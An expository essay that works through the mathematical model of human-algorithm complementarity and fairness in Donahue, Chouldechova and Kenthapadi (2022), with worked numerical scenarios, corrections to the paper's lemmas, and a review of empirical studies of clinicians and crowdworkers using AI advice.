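# Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) on when a human and an algorithm together outperform both, and who benefits

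## What does the paper ask, and how does it model a person using an algorithm?

In human-algorithm collaboration, a person makes a prediction after seeing an algorithm's prediction for the same case. For example, a judge looks at a risk score before deciding on bail, or a doctor looks at an automated reading of a record before making a diagnosis. Because the person makes the final decision, the person's accuracy after seeing the algorithm's output is what counts, and it can differ a good deal from the algorithm's own accuracy. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, built a small mathematical model of this arrangement to work out when the two together can be more accurate than either alone, and which kinds of cases gain or lose. The paper is theoretical, and they made up its error figures to show what can happen rather than measuring them.

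Their main example is a doctor who reads a medical record and grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Unaided doctors in the example are off by 0.75 of a grade on average. A data science team then builds an algorithm that is off by 0.5 on average. Doctors will not simply copy its grades, because they have talked to the patient and have years of practice, and they may also trust their own judgement when they shouldn't. The average error of doctors using the algorithm can't be worked out from these two averages alone. The authors construct three scenarios, all with the same 0.75 and 0.5, in which doctors using the algorithm are off by 0.79, 0.53 and 0.45 on average.

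Donahue, then at Cornell, did the work as an intern at Amazon. Kenthapadi also worked at Amazon at the time, and Chouldechova held posts at both Amazon and Carnegie Mellon. The paper appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Donahue has since been a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Kate Donahue* page, she starts there as an assistant professor of computer science in summer 2026.

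### Better than both

A prediction's loss is a number, zero or greater, that measures how wrong the prediction is. Let H be the average loss of the unaided human, A that of the algorithm alone, and C that of the human using the algorithm. The system shows complementarity when C < min(A, H), meaning that the human using the algorithm has a strictly lower average loss than either the human or the algorithm alone. Donahue and colleagues take this definition from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), an experimental study that appeared at the CHI conference in 2021.

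Complementarity is a demanding standard, and Donahue and colleagues grant that a team can be worth having without meeting it. A hospital whose doctors go from 0.75 to 0.53 with the algorithm's help has improved, even if the algorithm alone would have reached 0.5. They focus on complementarity because it gives the strongest incentive to adopt a combined system. Bansal and colleagues had similarly argued that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it adds utility. If C is above A, the doctor's involvement makes grading less accurate, and a hospital that cared only about accuracy would leave the grading to the algorithm.

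That reasoning applies only where the algorithm could do the grading. Where law or ethics demands a human decision, the choice is between a doctor with the algorithm and a doctor without it, so the combined system only has to beat H. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to the standard more broadly. They argue that complementarity should not be a goal in itself, partly because a very poor human and a very poor algorithm can achieve it just by being less bad together. They instead treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a human and an AI system form a reliable process for a task.

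Real teams seldom outperform both the person and the AI. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies in which an AI system explained its recommendations to people, and the team did not beat the AI alone in any of them. In one, people who estimated house prices were off by $331,000 on average, the model by $200,000, and people with the model's help by $232,000. The AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, which left them little to correct. For their own experiments, with 1,626 users, Bansal and colleagues chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the teams then outperformed both in every team condition. On one task, judging whether a beer review was positive or negative, unaided participants got 82% right and the AI 84%, while participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%.

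*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of research up to 2023. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Human-AI teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

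The average combines gains and losses. Where the human alone was better than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, teams fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research group's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and the team got 69%, while on bird photographs, people alone got 81% and the team got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, a conjecture that bears on the quantity at the centre of Donahue and colleagues' model.

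Most of the AI in that sample was not generative. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which includes only experiments with generative AI and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The estimates from its 420 papers are +0.53 against the human alone and −0.35 against the better of the two (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate is based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The earlier estimate was −0.23, but the difference is not good evidence of a decline. Both estimates are negative, even though the technology changed and almost all the studies are different.

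### Regimes, losses and the combining rule

A hospital cannot predict from a pooled average which of the three outcomes to expect, because the outcome depends on which cases the doctor gets wrong, which the algorithm gets wrong, and whose judgement prevails in each. Donahue and colleagues therefore divide all possible cases into N regimes. Within a regime, the human's loss is the same for every case, and so is the algorithm's. Blurred scans might form one regime and sharp scans another. A regime may coincide with a social group, but it need not. Regime i occurs with probability pᵢ, and the probabilities sum to 1. The division loses no generality because N can be as large as needed. Neither the doctor nor the algorithm needs any information about the regimes.

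In regime i the unaided human has loss hᵢ, the algorithm has loss aᵢ, and the human using the algorithm has loss cᵢ. The averages weight each regime by how common it is:

H = p₁h₁ + … + p_N h_N,  A = p₁a₁ + … + p_N a_N,  C = p₁c₁ + … + p_N c_N.

A doctor who thought "2" and sees that the algorithm predicts "3" combines the two predictions into a final one. The authors combine losses instead, because they find it easier. Their combining rule takes the algorithm's loss a and the person's loss h and returns the combined loss c. It represents everything about how the person uses the advice, sensibly or not, so a designer usually cannot set it. The authors make two assumptions about this rule.

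- **Assumption 1:** c depends only on a and h. Two regimes with the same pair of losses must have the same combined loss. It would fail if the human had a loss of 3% and the algorithm 5% in both of two regimes, while the human using the algorithm had 3% in one and 4% in the other.
- **Assumption 2:** in every regime, c lies between a and h, so that min(a, h) ≤ c ≤ max(a, h). It would fail if the human had 4%, the algorithm 6% and the combination 3%.

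Without the second assumption, one could get complementarity by stipulating a low c everywhere. Real people may not obey the bound, since a doctor who averages two grades that err in opposite directions can break it.

Together the assumptions let the authors replace c with a weight. Any number between a and h is a weighted average of the two, so

c = (1 − w)a + wh,  with w = (c − a)/(h − a) whenever a ≠ h.

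Assumption 2 guarantees that w is between 0 and 1, because c − a is either zero or has the same sign as h − a, and is no larger in size. If a = h, the assumption forces c to equal both, so any weight gives the correct c, and the authors pick ½. Assumption 1 makes w a function of a and h alone. At w = 1 the loss is the same as if the doctor ignored the algorithm, and at w = 0 it is the same as if she copied it. For values in between, one can picture a doctor who uses her own grade in a share w of the regime's cases and the algorithm's in the rest, with no further ability to tell which is right in a particular case.

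The simplest rule is to pick the lower loss, with w = 1 if h ≤ a and w = 0 otherwise, so that c = min(a, h). This rule does at least as well as any other that satisfies Assumption 2, but the authors doubt that it describes how anyone behaves.

Donahue and colleagues adapt a more forgiving rule from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020). The human relies on whichever source has the lower loss with probability p, and on the other source with probability 1 − p. The weight on the human is then p where h ≤ a and 1 − p elsewhere. In the original model, the user sees how confident the algorithm is and either accepts its recommendation or solves the task themselves, which takes effort. Under the settings of that paper's main experiments, even a user who never makes a mistake accepts any recommendation with at least 75% confidence, to save effort. Donahue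 and colleagues leave effort out and keep the imperfect choice between two sources.

A third rule follows Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, who recruited more than 1,100 crowdworkers for tasks such as naming the city in a photograph. Participants answered on a slider, saw advice, and answered again. Many did not change their answers. Whether they did depended on whether they believed people or AI to be better at the task, and those who changed their answers used the advice in much the same way whatever its source. Vodrahalli and colleagues concluded that people first decide whether to use advice at all and then how far. Donahue and colleagues translate this into a rule where w, the weight on the human, is 1 unless the algorithm's loss is lower than the human's by more than some margin ε. Past that margin, w depends on the size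 of the gap. Their description is slightly inconsistent, because the text introduces the function of the gap as the probability of taking the advice, whereas the formula uses it as the weight on the human. Their rule also has people respond to actual losses, whereas the participants had only their beliefs to go on.

### Three scenarios with the same averages

Suppose now that medical records come in two regimes, each making up half of all cases. The three scenarios look like this, with the combined losses rounded to two places:

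| Scenario | Regime | Human alone (h) | Algorithm alone (a) | Weight on the human (w) | Human using the algorithm (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 1 | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | **0.79** |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | **0.53** |
| 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
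| 3 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | **0.45** |

In Scenario 1 the doctor gives more weight to whichever judge is less accurate, herself or the algorithm. In regime 1 her loss is nearly three times the algorithm's, but she mostly trusts herself, so the combined loss is 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.935. In regime 2 she is the better judge but mostly defers to the algorithm, so the combined loss is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.635. Overall, the loss would have been lower if the hospital had not bought the algorithm and she had worked alone.

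Scenario 2 keeps the same losses but changes the weights, so that the doctor now leans towards the better source in each regime. The combined loss C falls well below her own loss of 0.75 but stays slightly above the algorithm's 0.5, which is also the usual pattern in the experiments. Scenario 3 keeps the weights of Scenario 2 and spreads the losses further apart. C drops to 0.45, even though the doctor is no better at choosing whom to trust.

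All three scenarios follow the rule with probability p, where p is 0.1, 0.75 and 0.75 respectively. With the losses of the first two scenarios, C is 0.825 − 0.4p, so the doctor has to favor the better source more than 81% of the time to beat the algorithm. With the losses of Scenario 3, C is 0.975 − 0.7p, and she needs to favor it only about 68% of the time. A given skill at choosing between the two sources lowers C more when the sources differ more within each regime.

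C can be below both averages even though c lies between a and h in every regime, because Assumption 2 compares c with the better source in that regime, and the better source can differ between regimes. In Scenario 3, the doctor using the algorithm never matches the better source. Her loss is 0.44 in regime 1, where the algorithm alone has 0.20, and 0.46 in regime 2, where she alone would have had 0.35. But she avoids the worst loss of each. Compared with the algorithm alone, her loss is about 0.24 higher in regime 1 and about 0.34 lower in regime 2. Since the regimes are equally common, her average loss is 0.05 lower. Compared with working unaided, her loss is about 0.71 lower in regime 1 and about 0.11 higher in regime 2, so her average loss is 0.30 lower.

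The lowest C that Assumption 2 permits is the average of the lower loss in each regime. In Scenario 3 this is (0.20 + 0.35)/2 = 0.275. In Scenarios 1 and 2 it is (0.35 + 0.50)/2 = 0.425, which is still below 0.5, so the doctor could have achieved complementarity there too with different weights. If the algorithm had been better in both regimes, the lowest possible C would have been A, and no choice of weights could have achieved complementarity.

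## When can the combination beat both the human and the algorithm?

When the algorithm's average loss is no higher than the person's (A ≤ H), as in all three scenarios, complementarity means C < A. The gap between A and C follows from the weight on the human. In each regime c = (1 − w)a + wh, which is the same as a − w(a − h). Averaging over the regimes, with each counted according to how common it is, gives

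A − C = average of w(a − h).

If the doctor gives her own judgement some weight in a regime, that regime adds to this gain when her loss there is lower than the algorithm's and reduces it when her loss is higher. Where she gives her own judgement no weight (w = 0), she copies the algorithm and the regime doesn't affect the gain.

The covariance of two quantities, written Cov, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if one tends to be high where the other is high. Since the average of a − h is A − H,

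A − C = Cov(w, a − h) − (H − A) × (average of w).

Complementarity holds exactly when the right-hand side is positive. This is Lemma 7 of Donahue and colleagues, who write it with each loss's deviation from its own average, which leaves the covariance unchanged. In words, the doctor must lean on her own judgement more where the algorithm is comparatively weak, and by enough to offset the algorithm's lead on average. That lead is 0.25 in the three scenarios and the average weight is 0.5, so the covariance has to exceed 0.125:

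| Scenario | Cov(w, a − h) | (H − A) × average of w | A − C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | 0.125 | −0.285 | 0.785 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.125 | −0.025 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The covariance needed to beat the algorithm falls as the average weight on the doctor's judgement falls. For example, with the losses of Scenario 2, the doctor could copy the algorithm throughout regime 1 and give herself a weight of only 0.1 in regime 2, where she is the better judge. The covariance would be only 0.02, but this exceeds the second term, 0.0125, and C is 0.4925. The combination beats the algorithm with far less use of her judgement than in Scenario 2 because she uses it only where it is better than the algorithm's.

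If the person has the lower average loss instead, the relevant gain is H − C, which equals the same covariance minus (A − H) × (1 − average of w).

### Cases where complementarity is impossible

Three of the paper's impossibility results follow almost immediately. One is Lemma 2, which covers the case where the human's loss and the algorithm's loss are both constant across regimes. Their difference, a − h, is then constant too, so its covariance with anything is zero and A − C cannot be positive. If only one of the losses varies, complementarity may still be possible.

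The covariance is also zero if the weight is the same in every regime (Corollary 1). C is then A + w(H − A), which lies between the two averages. A doctor who gave herself a weight of one half everywhere would have an average loss of 0.625 in all three scenarios, however far apart the losses in each regime were. Donahue and colleagues suggest that a constant weight might describe someone who does not know the loss rates or decides to ignore them.

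The dominance result (Lemma 3) is easier to see from the first form of the identity. If a ≤ h in every regime, w(a − h) is never positive, so its average, A − C, isn't either, and C is at least A. If h ≤ a in every regime, the same argument applies to H − C, the average of (1 − w)(h − a), so C is at least H. Regimes where a = h add zero to both averages, so ties don't change either result.

Lemma 4 needs a separate argument, because it concerns the shape of the combining rule. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average. Squaring is convex, for example: the squares of 1 and 3 average 5, while the square of their average is 4. If the combining rule c(a, h) is convex in the pair (a, h), then

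C = average of c(a, h) ≥ c(A, H) ≥ min(A, H).

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second applies Assumption 2 to the pair of averages. So a convex rule can never give complementarity. One example of a convex rule is c = max(a, h), which always gives the higher of the two losses.

A less obvious example is the rule from the three scenarios, under which the person relies on the better source with probability p. It can be rewritten as

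c = (a + h)/2 − (p − ½)|a − h|.

The absolute difference |a − h| is convex, so the whole rule is convex whenever p is ½ or less. Someone who picks the better source no more than half the time therefore cannot beat both sources, whatever the losses are. When p is above ½, the last term lowers c, and a wider gap between the two sources lowers it further, which is why the wider gaps in Scenario 3 helped the doctor.

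### Two regimes, and a gap in Lemma 5

For two regimes, Donahue and colleagues turn the general condition into a minimum for how much the losses must vary. Let δₐ = a₁ − A and δₕ = h₁ − H be the amounts by which the two losses in regime 1 differ from their averages. The deviations in regime 2 are then fixed, because each pair has to average to zero. Substituting them into the identity gives

A − C = p₁(w₁ − w₂)(δₐ − δₕ) − (H − A)(p₁w₁ + p₂w₂).

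Lemma 5, as printed, states that for A ≤ H the system shows complementarity whenever

(H − A) × (w₁ + (p₂/p₁)w₂) / |w₂ − w₁| < |δₐ − δₕ|.

This follows only under a further condition. The first term of A − C is positive only if w₁ − w₂ and δₐ − δₕ have the same sign, that is, if the person gives herself more weight in the regime where the algorithm is comparatively weak. The proof in the appendix uses this condition and works through both cases, but the statement takes absolute values and leaves the condition out. The omission remains in the version published at FAccT.

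Scenario 1 is a counterexample to the printed version. There δₐ is −0.15 and δₕ is 0.25, so the right-hand side is 0.4, and the left-hand side is 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.1)/0.8 = 0.3125. The inequality holds, yet C is 0.785, because the doctor relies on the wrong source in each regime. More variation would make C worse. With the same weights but Scenario 3's losses, the right-hand side rises to 0.7 and C to 0.905.

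The repaired condition does explain why a regime can be hard for both. One might expect complementarity to require that the doctor struggles where the algorithm does well and the other way round, as in Scenario 3. If blurred scans were harder for everyone, that would be bad news. Lemma 6 states that complementarity is possible anyway, and Donahue and colleagues prove it with an example:

| Regime | Human alone (h) | Algorithm alone (a) | Weight on the human (w) | Human using the algorithm (c) |
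|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | **0.45** |

Both the doctor and the algorithm have a higher loss in regime 1, and C is still 0.45. From these losses, δₐ = 0.03 and δₕ = 0.73. (The captions in the paper swap the two deviations, both here and for Scenario 3, where the correct values are δₐ = −0.3 and δₕ = 0.4. The swap does not affect the size of the difference, which is 0.7 each time.)

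C is the same as in Scenario 3 because the example is Scenario 3 with 0.33 added to both losses in regime 1 and subtracted from both in regime 2. The gain A − C depends on the losses only through a − h, so making a regime harder by the same amount for both sources does not change the gain as long as the weights stay the same.

Complementarity requires the difference between the human's and the algorithm's losses to vary. How much it must vary depends on the gap between their average losses and on how well the person chooses. Donahue and colleagues conclude that human and algorithmic error rates "must be highly variable", but large variation in each is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. If both losses vary widely but always rise and fall by the same amount, a − h is constant and complementarity is impossible. If the average losses are equal (A = H), any positive covariance is enough,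 however small the variation.

### How could a person know where to rely on which source?

The doctor does not see the regimes, and she learns how often she and the algorithm are wrong only afterwards, if at all. When she decides, she has only a sense of her own confidence and perhaps a probability from the algorithm. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) asked what anyone can guarantee with only this information.

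In their setting, every case has a yes-or-no answer, and two or more agents each give a probability of "yes". The agents are assumed to be calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which an agent gives 70%, the answer is yes in 70%. This assumption is generous, since real doctors often aren't calibrated. On its own, each agent answers yes if its probability is above one half. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule for turning all the probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them or following the most confident agent.

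Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They call a strategy non-collaborative if it always gives the answer of one particular agent, except possibly when another agent is completely certain. When the favored agent gives a probability of exactly one half, the strategy must break the tie the same way each time. They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

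They start the proof with a strategy that sometimes overrules each agent. For each agent, they take a combination of probabilities at which the strategy overrules that agent, and build a set of cases in which this combination comes up and the strategy's answer is wrong. On that set, the overruled agent is more accurate than the strategy, and every other agent is at least as accurate as the strategy. Mixing the sets in equal parts gives a setting in which the strategy is less accurate than every agent.

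Their construction is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that a doctor and an algorithm assess 64 patients, and the strategy is to follow whichever is more confident:

| Group | Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of disease | Algorithm's probability of disease | Strategy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | ill | 60% | 10% | healthy |
| 2 | 2 | healthy | 60% | 0% | healthy |
| 3 | 27 | healthy | 0% | 10% | healthy |
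| 4 | 3 | ill | 10% | 60% | healthy |
| 5 | 2 | healthy | 0% | 60% | healthy |
| 6 | 27 | healthy | 10% | 0% | healthy |

The doctor and the algorithm are both calibrated. Each gives a probability of 60% to five patients, of whom three are ill, and 10% to thirty, of whom three are ill. Each makes five mistakes alone. The strategy makes six because it misses every ill patient, and averaging the two probabilities gives the same six mistakes. In the identity, H = A for this example, so only the covariance matters, and it is −1/64.

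A probability can be calibrated overall and badly wrong once one knows what the other agent thinks. The algorithm's 10% is correct on average, but all the patients to whom it gives 10% and the doctor gives 60% are ill. The exception is a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because a calibrated agent that gives one is right every time, whatever the other agent believes. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest one safe arrangement, in which one party decides and the other overrides only the mistakes it is certain about. The guarantee no longer holds if the second party overrides when it is only 95% sure.

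Peng and colleagues read the 2022 paper as showing that complementarity is achievable exactly when each agent has an advantage on some subset of cases. That is right if "achievable" means that some combining rule would beat both agents. Lemma 3 rules out complementarity when one source dominates the other, and if each is strictly better in some regime, a rule that picks the source with the lower loss in every regime beats both. A particular doctor may still fail to achieve complementarity, as in Scenario 2. Peng and colleagues add that the agents' predictions alone do not in general reveal where each has its advantage. Finding this out requires data on how both did on the same cases.

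The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every possible setting, so a strategy that fails on constructed patients may still work well on a hospital's real patients. It also applies only to yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong. With squared error, averaging the probabilities does meet the reliability standard.

There is some evidence on how well confidence works in practice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 78.0%. Because the two averages are only 2.8 points apart, the second term of the identity is at most 0.028, so even slightly well-placed trust should have been enough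 to beat both.

Shi and colleagues mostly found no gain from choosing between the human and the AI answer by confidence. They tried rules for doing this in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even the rule that did best on the test questions in each combination was, on average, 0.3 percentage points worse than the better single source. They had fitted the rules to data on who was right, the kind of remedy Peng and colleagues recommend, so having such data doesn't guarantee success.

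Showing people the AI's candidate answers did not solve the problem. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it, while on questions that Sonnet got right, it was 7.3 points higher with help. People moved towards the AI whether it was right or wrong, but the benefit requires them to do so only when it is right. The size of the effect is uncertain because these comparisons are observational and, on two of the eight datasets, the assistant could not search the web but the model used for comparison could.

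### When the AI alone does best

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists in France, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three. Clinicians without AI were correct 37.2% of the time, clinicians with AI were correct 57.5% of the time, and GPT-5 alone was correct 77.1% of the time. Because GPT-5 alone outperformed the clinicians who used it, one might conclude that it dominates them and that Lemma 3 applies.

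With the error rate as the loss, H = 0.628, C = 0.425 and A = 0.229. These averages are compatible with dominance but do not establish it. Suppose, for illustration, that on a fifth of the cases GPT-5 is wrong 60% of the time and clinicians 40%. GPT-5 would then need an error rate of about 14% on the rest, and clinicians about 69%, to produce the same averages. Neither would dominate, and a clinician who always relied on the better source for each group of cases would have an average loss of 0.189, lower than GPT-5's.

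Clinicians can also do worse than the AI because they give their own judgment too much weight when the AI is right, as clearly happened in this trial. Bentegeac and colleagues counted 178 answers that were wrong at first although GPT-5's suggestion was correct, and the clinicians corrected only 85 of them. The opposite error was rare, with only one of 69 initially correct answers becoming wrong after an incorrect suggestion. So at least part of the gap between C and A comes from how the clinicians used the advice, and using it better would shrink the gap whether or not GPT-5 dominates.

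Checking for dominance requires comparing the two sources case by case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions on knowledge, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. But on 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong.

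Whether that looks like dominance depends on how finely the cases are divided. People were ahead on only one of the eight datasets, a test of spotting deception, by 83.3% to 81.7%, a difference of one answer out of 60. If each dataset were a regime, the AI would come very close to dominating. But the model requires losses to be the same within each regime, and at the level of single questions the AI does not dominate. Still, some of the 8.9% will be lucky guesses that nobody could have picked out in advance, and choosing between the answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

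## Who gains and who loses when the combination beats both?

Complementarity requires the algorithm to be better than the doctor on some cases and worse on others, so some patients may gain more than others when the doctor takes its advice. If the cases where the algorithm is worse come mostly from one ethnic group, a hospital could lower its average loss while raising that group's loss. Donahue and colleagues study two aspects of this problem. A system has fairness of benefit if the human's loss in every regime is strictly lower with the algorithm than without it. Loss disparity is the gap between the highest and lowest loss across regimes.

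According to Lemma 8, a system with fairness of benefit cannot have complementarity. The proof is short. Rearranging c = (1 − w)a + wh gives

h − c = (1 − w)(h − a).

If every regime gains, the left-hand side is positive everywhere. Since 1 − w is never negative, h − a must also be positive everywhere, so the algorithm has a lower loss than the doctor in every regime. The algorithm therefore dominates the doctor, and C cannot be below A.

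The argument also works with the roles reversed. If adding a doctor to an automated system lowers the loss in every regime, the doctor must be better than the algorithm in each one, and C cannot be below H.

### Somebody may lose, but nobody has to

Lemma 8 only rules out a strict gain in every regime, so some regimes could gain while the others stay the same. Donahue and colleagues make a stronger claim in their introduction, where they write that under complementarity "at least one group does worse in the combined system" than with the human alone.

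Suppose the doctor in Scenario 3 always relies on whichever source has the lower loss. In regime 1 the loss falls from 1.15 to 0.20, and in regime 2 it stays at 0.35. C is 0.275, so the system has complementarity, and nobody is worse off.

If there is complementarity, the algorithm must have a higher loss than the human in at least one regime. Otherwise it would do at least as well as the human in every regime, and combining the two could not beat it. In a regime where the algorithm's loss is higher, the combined loss exceeds the human's by (1 − w)(a − h). Patients in that regime are therefore worse off than with the doctor alone, unless the doctor ignores the algorithm there (w = 1).

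Whether the human gives the algorithm weight where it is worse depends on the combining rule. If she picks the better source with some probability p below 1, she gives the algorithm some weight everywhere, so harm is unavoidable. Under the rule adapted from Vodrahalli and colleagues, she ignores the algorithm wherever it is worse, so no regime can lose, and complementarity is still possible. For example, with Scenario 3's losses, a small margin ε and a weight of 0.25 in regime 1, C is 0.39. The introduction's claim therefore fails for two of the paper's three example rules.

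Real doctors do not know exactly where the algorithm is worse, so some harm is likely in practice. A rough way to gauge this harm is to look only at cases where the AI was wrong. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed photographs of skin diseases to physicians, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. The physicians gave their diagnoses, then saw an AI system's suggestion and could change their answers. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell by 1.2 percentage points in both groups, too little to distinguish from no change. They replaced a correct leading diagnosis with the wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of these cases.

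Something similar happened in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings in debt cases where the defendant never responded. When the AI was wrong, reviewers who had its assistance were right slightly less often than reviewers who didn't. In both studies, people kept most, but not quite all, of their accuracy where the algorithm failed, which is close to the harmless case in which w = 1.

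### Regimes are not social groups

The introduction's claim is about groups, whereas Lemma 8 is about regimes, and one group usually has cases in several regimes. In Scenario 3 with its original weights, the doctor's loss falls by 0.7125 in regime 1 and rises by 0.1125 in regime 2. (The paper's discussion of this example swaps the two regimes.) If a share q of a group's cases is in regime 1, the group's average loss falls by

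0.7125q − 0.1125(1 − q) = 0.825q − 0.1125.

A group's average loss falls whenever q, the share of its cases in regime 1, is above about 14%. If two equally large groups have 30% and 70% of their cases in regime 1, their average losses fall by 0.135 and 0.465 respectively. Both groups gain, and the system still has complementarity, even though loss rises in one regime.

The group average can also hide substantial harm. In the group with 30% of its cases in regime 1, the other 70% have a higher loss than before. Whether a hospital should care more about the group as a whole or about those patients is an ethical question outside the model's scope.

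Regimes and groups coincide only if every patient in a group has the same pair of losses, one for the doctor and one for the algorithm, and that pair differs between groups. Lemma 8 would then apply to the groups directly.

Accuracy sometimes differs between groups. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, describes a test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images in which the model was significantly less accurate at diagnosing melanoma on darker skin. But skin tone alone doesn't reliably predict a doctor's loss. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 20 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin for Lyme disease, and 10 points less accurate for a type of skin lymphoma. For lichen planus, an inflammatory disease, they were if anything more accurate on dark skin. Dividing cases into regimes would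 therefore require separating them by disease as well as skin tone, and probably by many other factors.

### The gap between the best and the worst regime

Even if every group gains, some may gain much more than others, which is the concern behind loss disparity. In Scenario 3, the disparity is 0.80 for the doctor alone, 0.60 for the algorithm alone and 0.025 for the doctor using the algorithm. Slightly different weights, 0.263 in regime 1 and 0.778 in regime 2, would bring both combined losses to 0.45, so complementarity is compatible with equal losses.

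Lemma 9 concerns the two sources before anyone combines them. Writing εₐ and εₕ for the disparities of the algorithm and the human, it states that if A ≤ H, complementarity implies

A − C + (H − A) × (average of w) < εₐ + εₕ.

The left-hand side is the covariance between w and a − h, which is 0.175 in Scenario 3. The bound is correct but very loose, since the disparities in that scenario add up to 1.4, eight times as much.

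A sharper one follows from Grüss's inequality, a standard result that the covariance of two quantities is at most a quarter of the product of their ranges. The range of a − h cannot exceed εₐ + εₕ, so

εₐ + εₕ ≥ 4 × Cov(w, a − h) / (range of w).

In Scenario 3 the weights range from 0.25 to 0.75, and the right-hand side is 4 × 0.175/0.5 = 1.4, which equals the actual sum. A person who adjusts her reliance only slightly between regimes therefore needs larger disparities to get the same covariance.

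Donahue and colleagues conclude that complementarity conflicts with the goal of minimizing loss disparity. That is true of the two sources taken separately. But patients experience the combined loss, and its disparity can be smaller than either, as in Scenario 3, or larger, as in this example with three equally common regimes:

| Regime | Human alone (h) | Algorithm alone (a) | Weight on the human (w) | Human using the algorithm (c) |
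|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.44 | | **0.40** |
| Loss disparity | 0.80 | 0.83 | | **0.845** |

The system has complementarity, and its disparity (0.84 as rounded in the paper) is slightly wider than that of either source. But the highest loss is 0.895, down from 0.95 for the unaided human. The gap is wider because regime 2 improved enormously. Only regime 3 did worse, with its loss rising from 0.15 to 0.255, which is still far below the loss in regime 1. A hospital that looked only at the size of the gap would miss these changes in loss.

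Lemma 10 gives a condition that prevents such widening. The condition concerns the regimes where the combined loss is highest and lowest. If the human is at least as good as the algorithm in one of them and the algorithm is at least as good as the human in the other, the combined disparity is at most the larger of εₐ and εₕ.

To see why, suppose the algorithm has a higher loss than the human in the regime where c is highest and a lower loss in the regime where c is lowest. Because c lies between a and h, it is at most the algorithm's loss in the first regime and at least the algorithm's loss in the second. The combined disparity is therefore at most the difference between those two algorithm losses, which cannot exceed εₐ. If the human has the higher loss in the first regime and the lower loss in the second, the same reasoning gives a bound of εₕ.

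The three-regime example fails the condition because the algorithm has the lower loss in regimes 1 and 2. (The paper's text mistakenly describes the human as dominating there.) A counterexample needs at least three regimes because, with only two, complementarity requires the human and the algorithm to each be strictly better in one of them, which always satisfies the condition.

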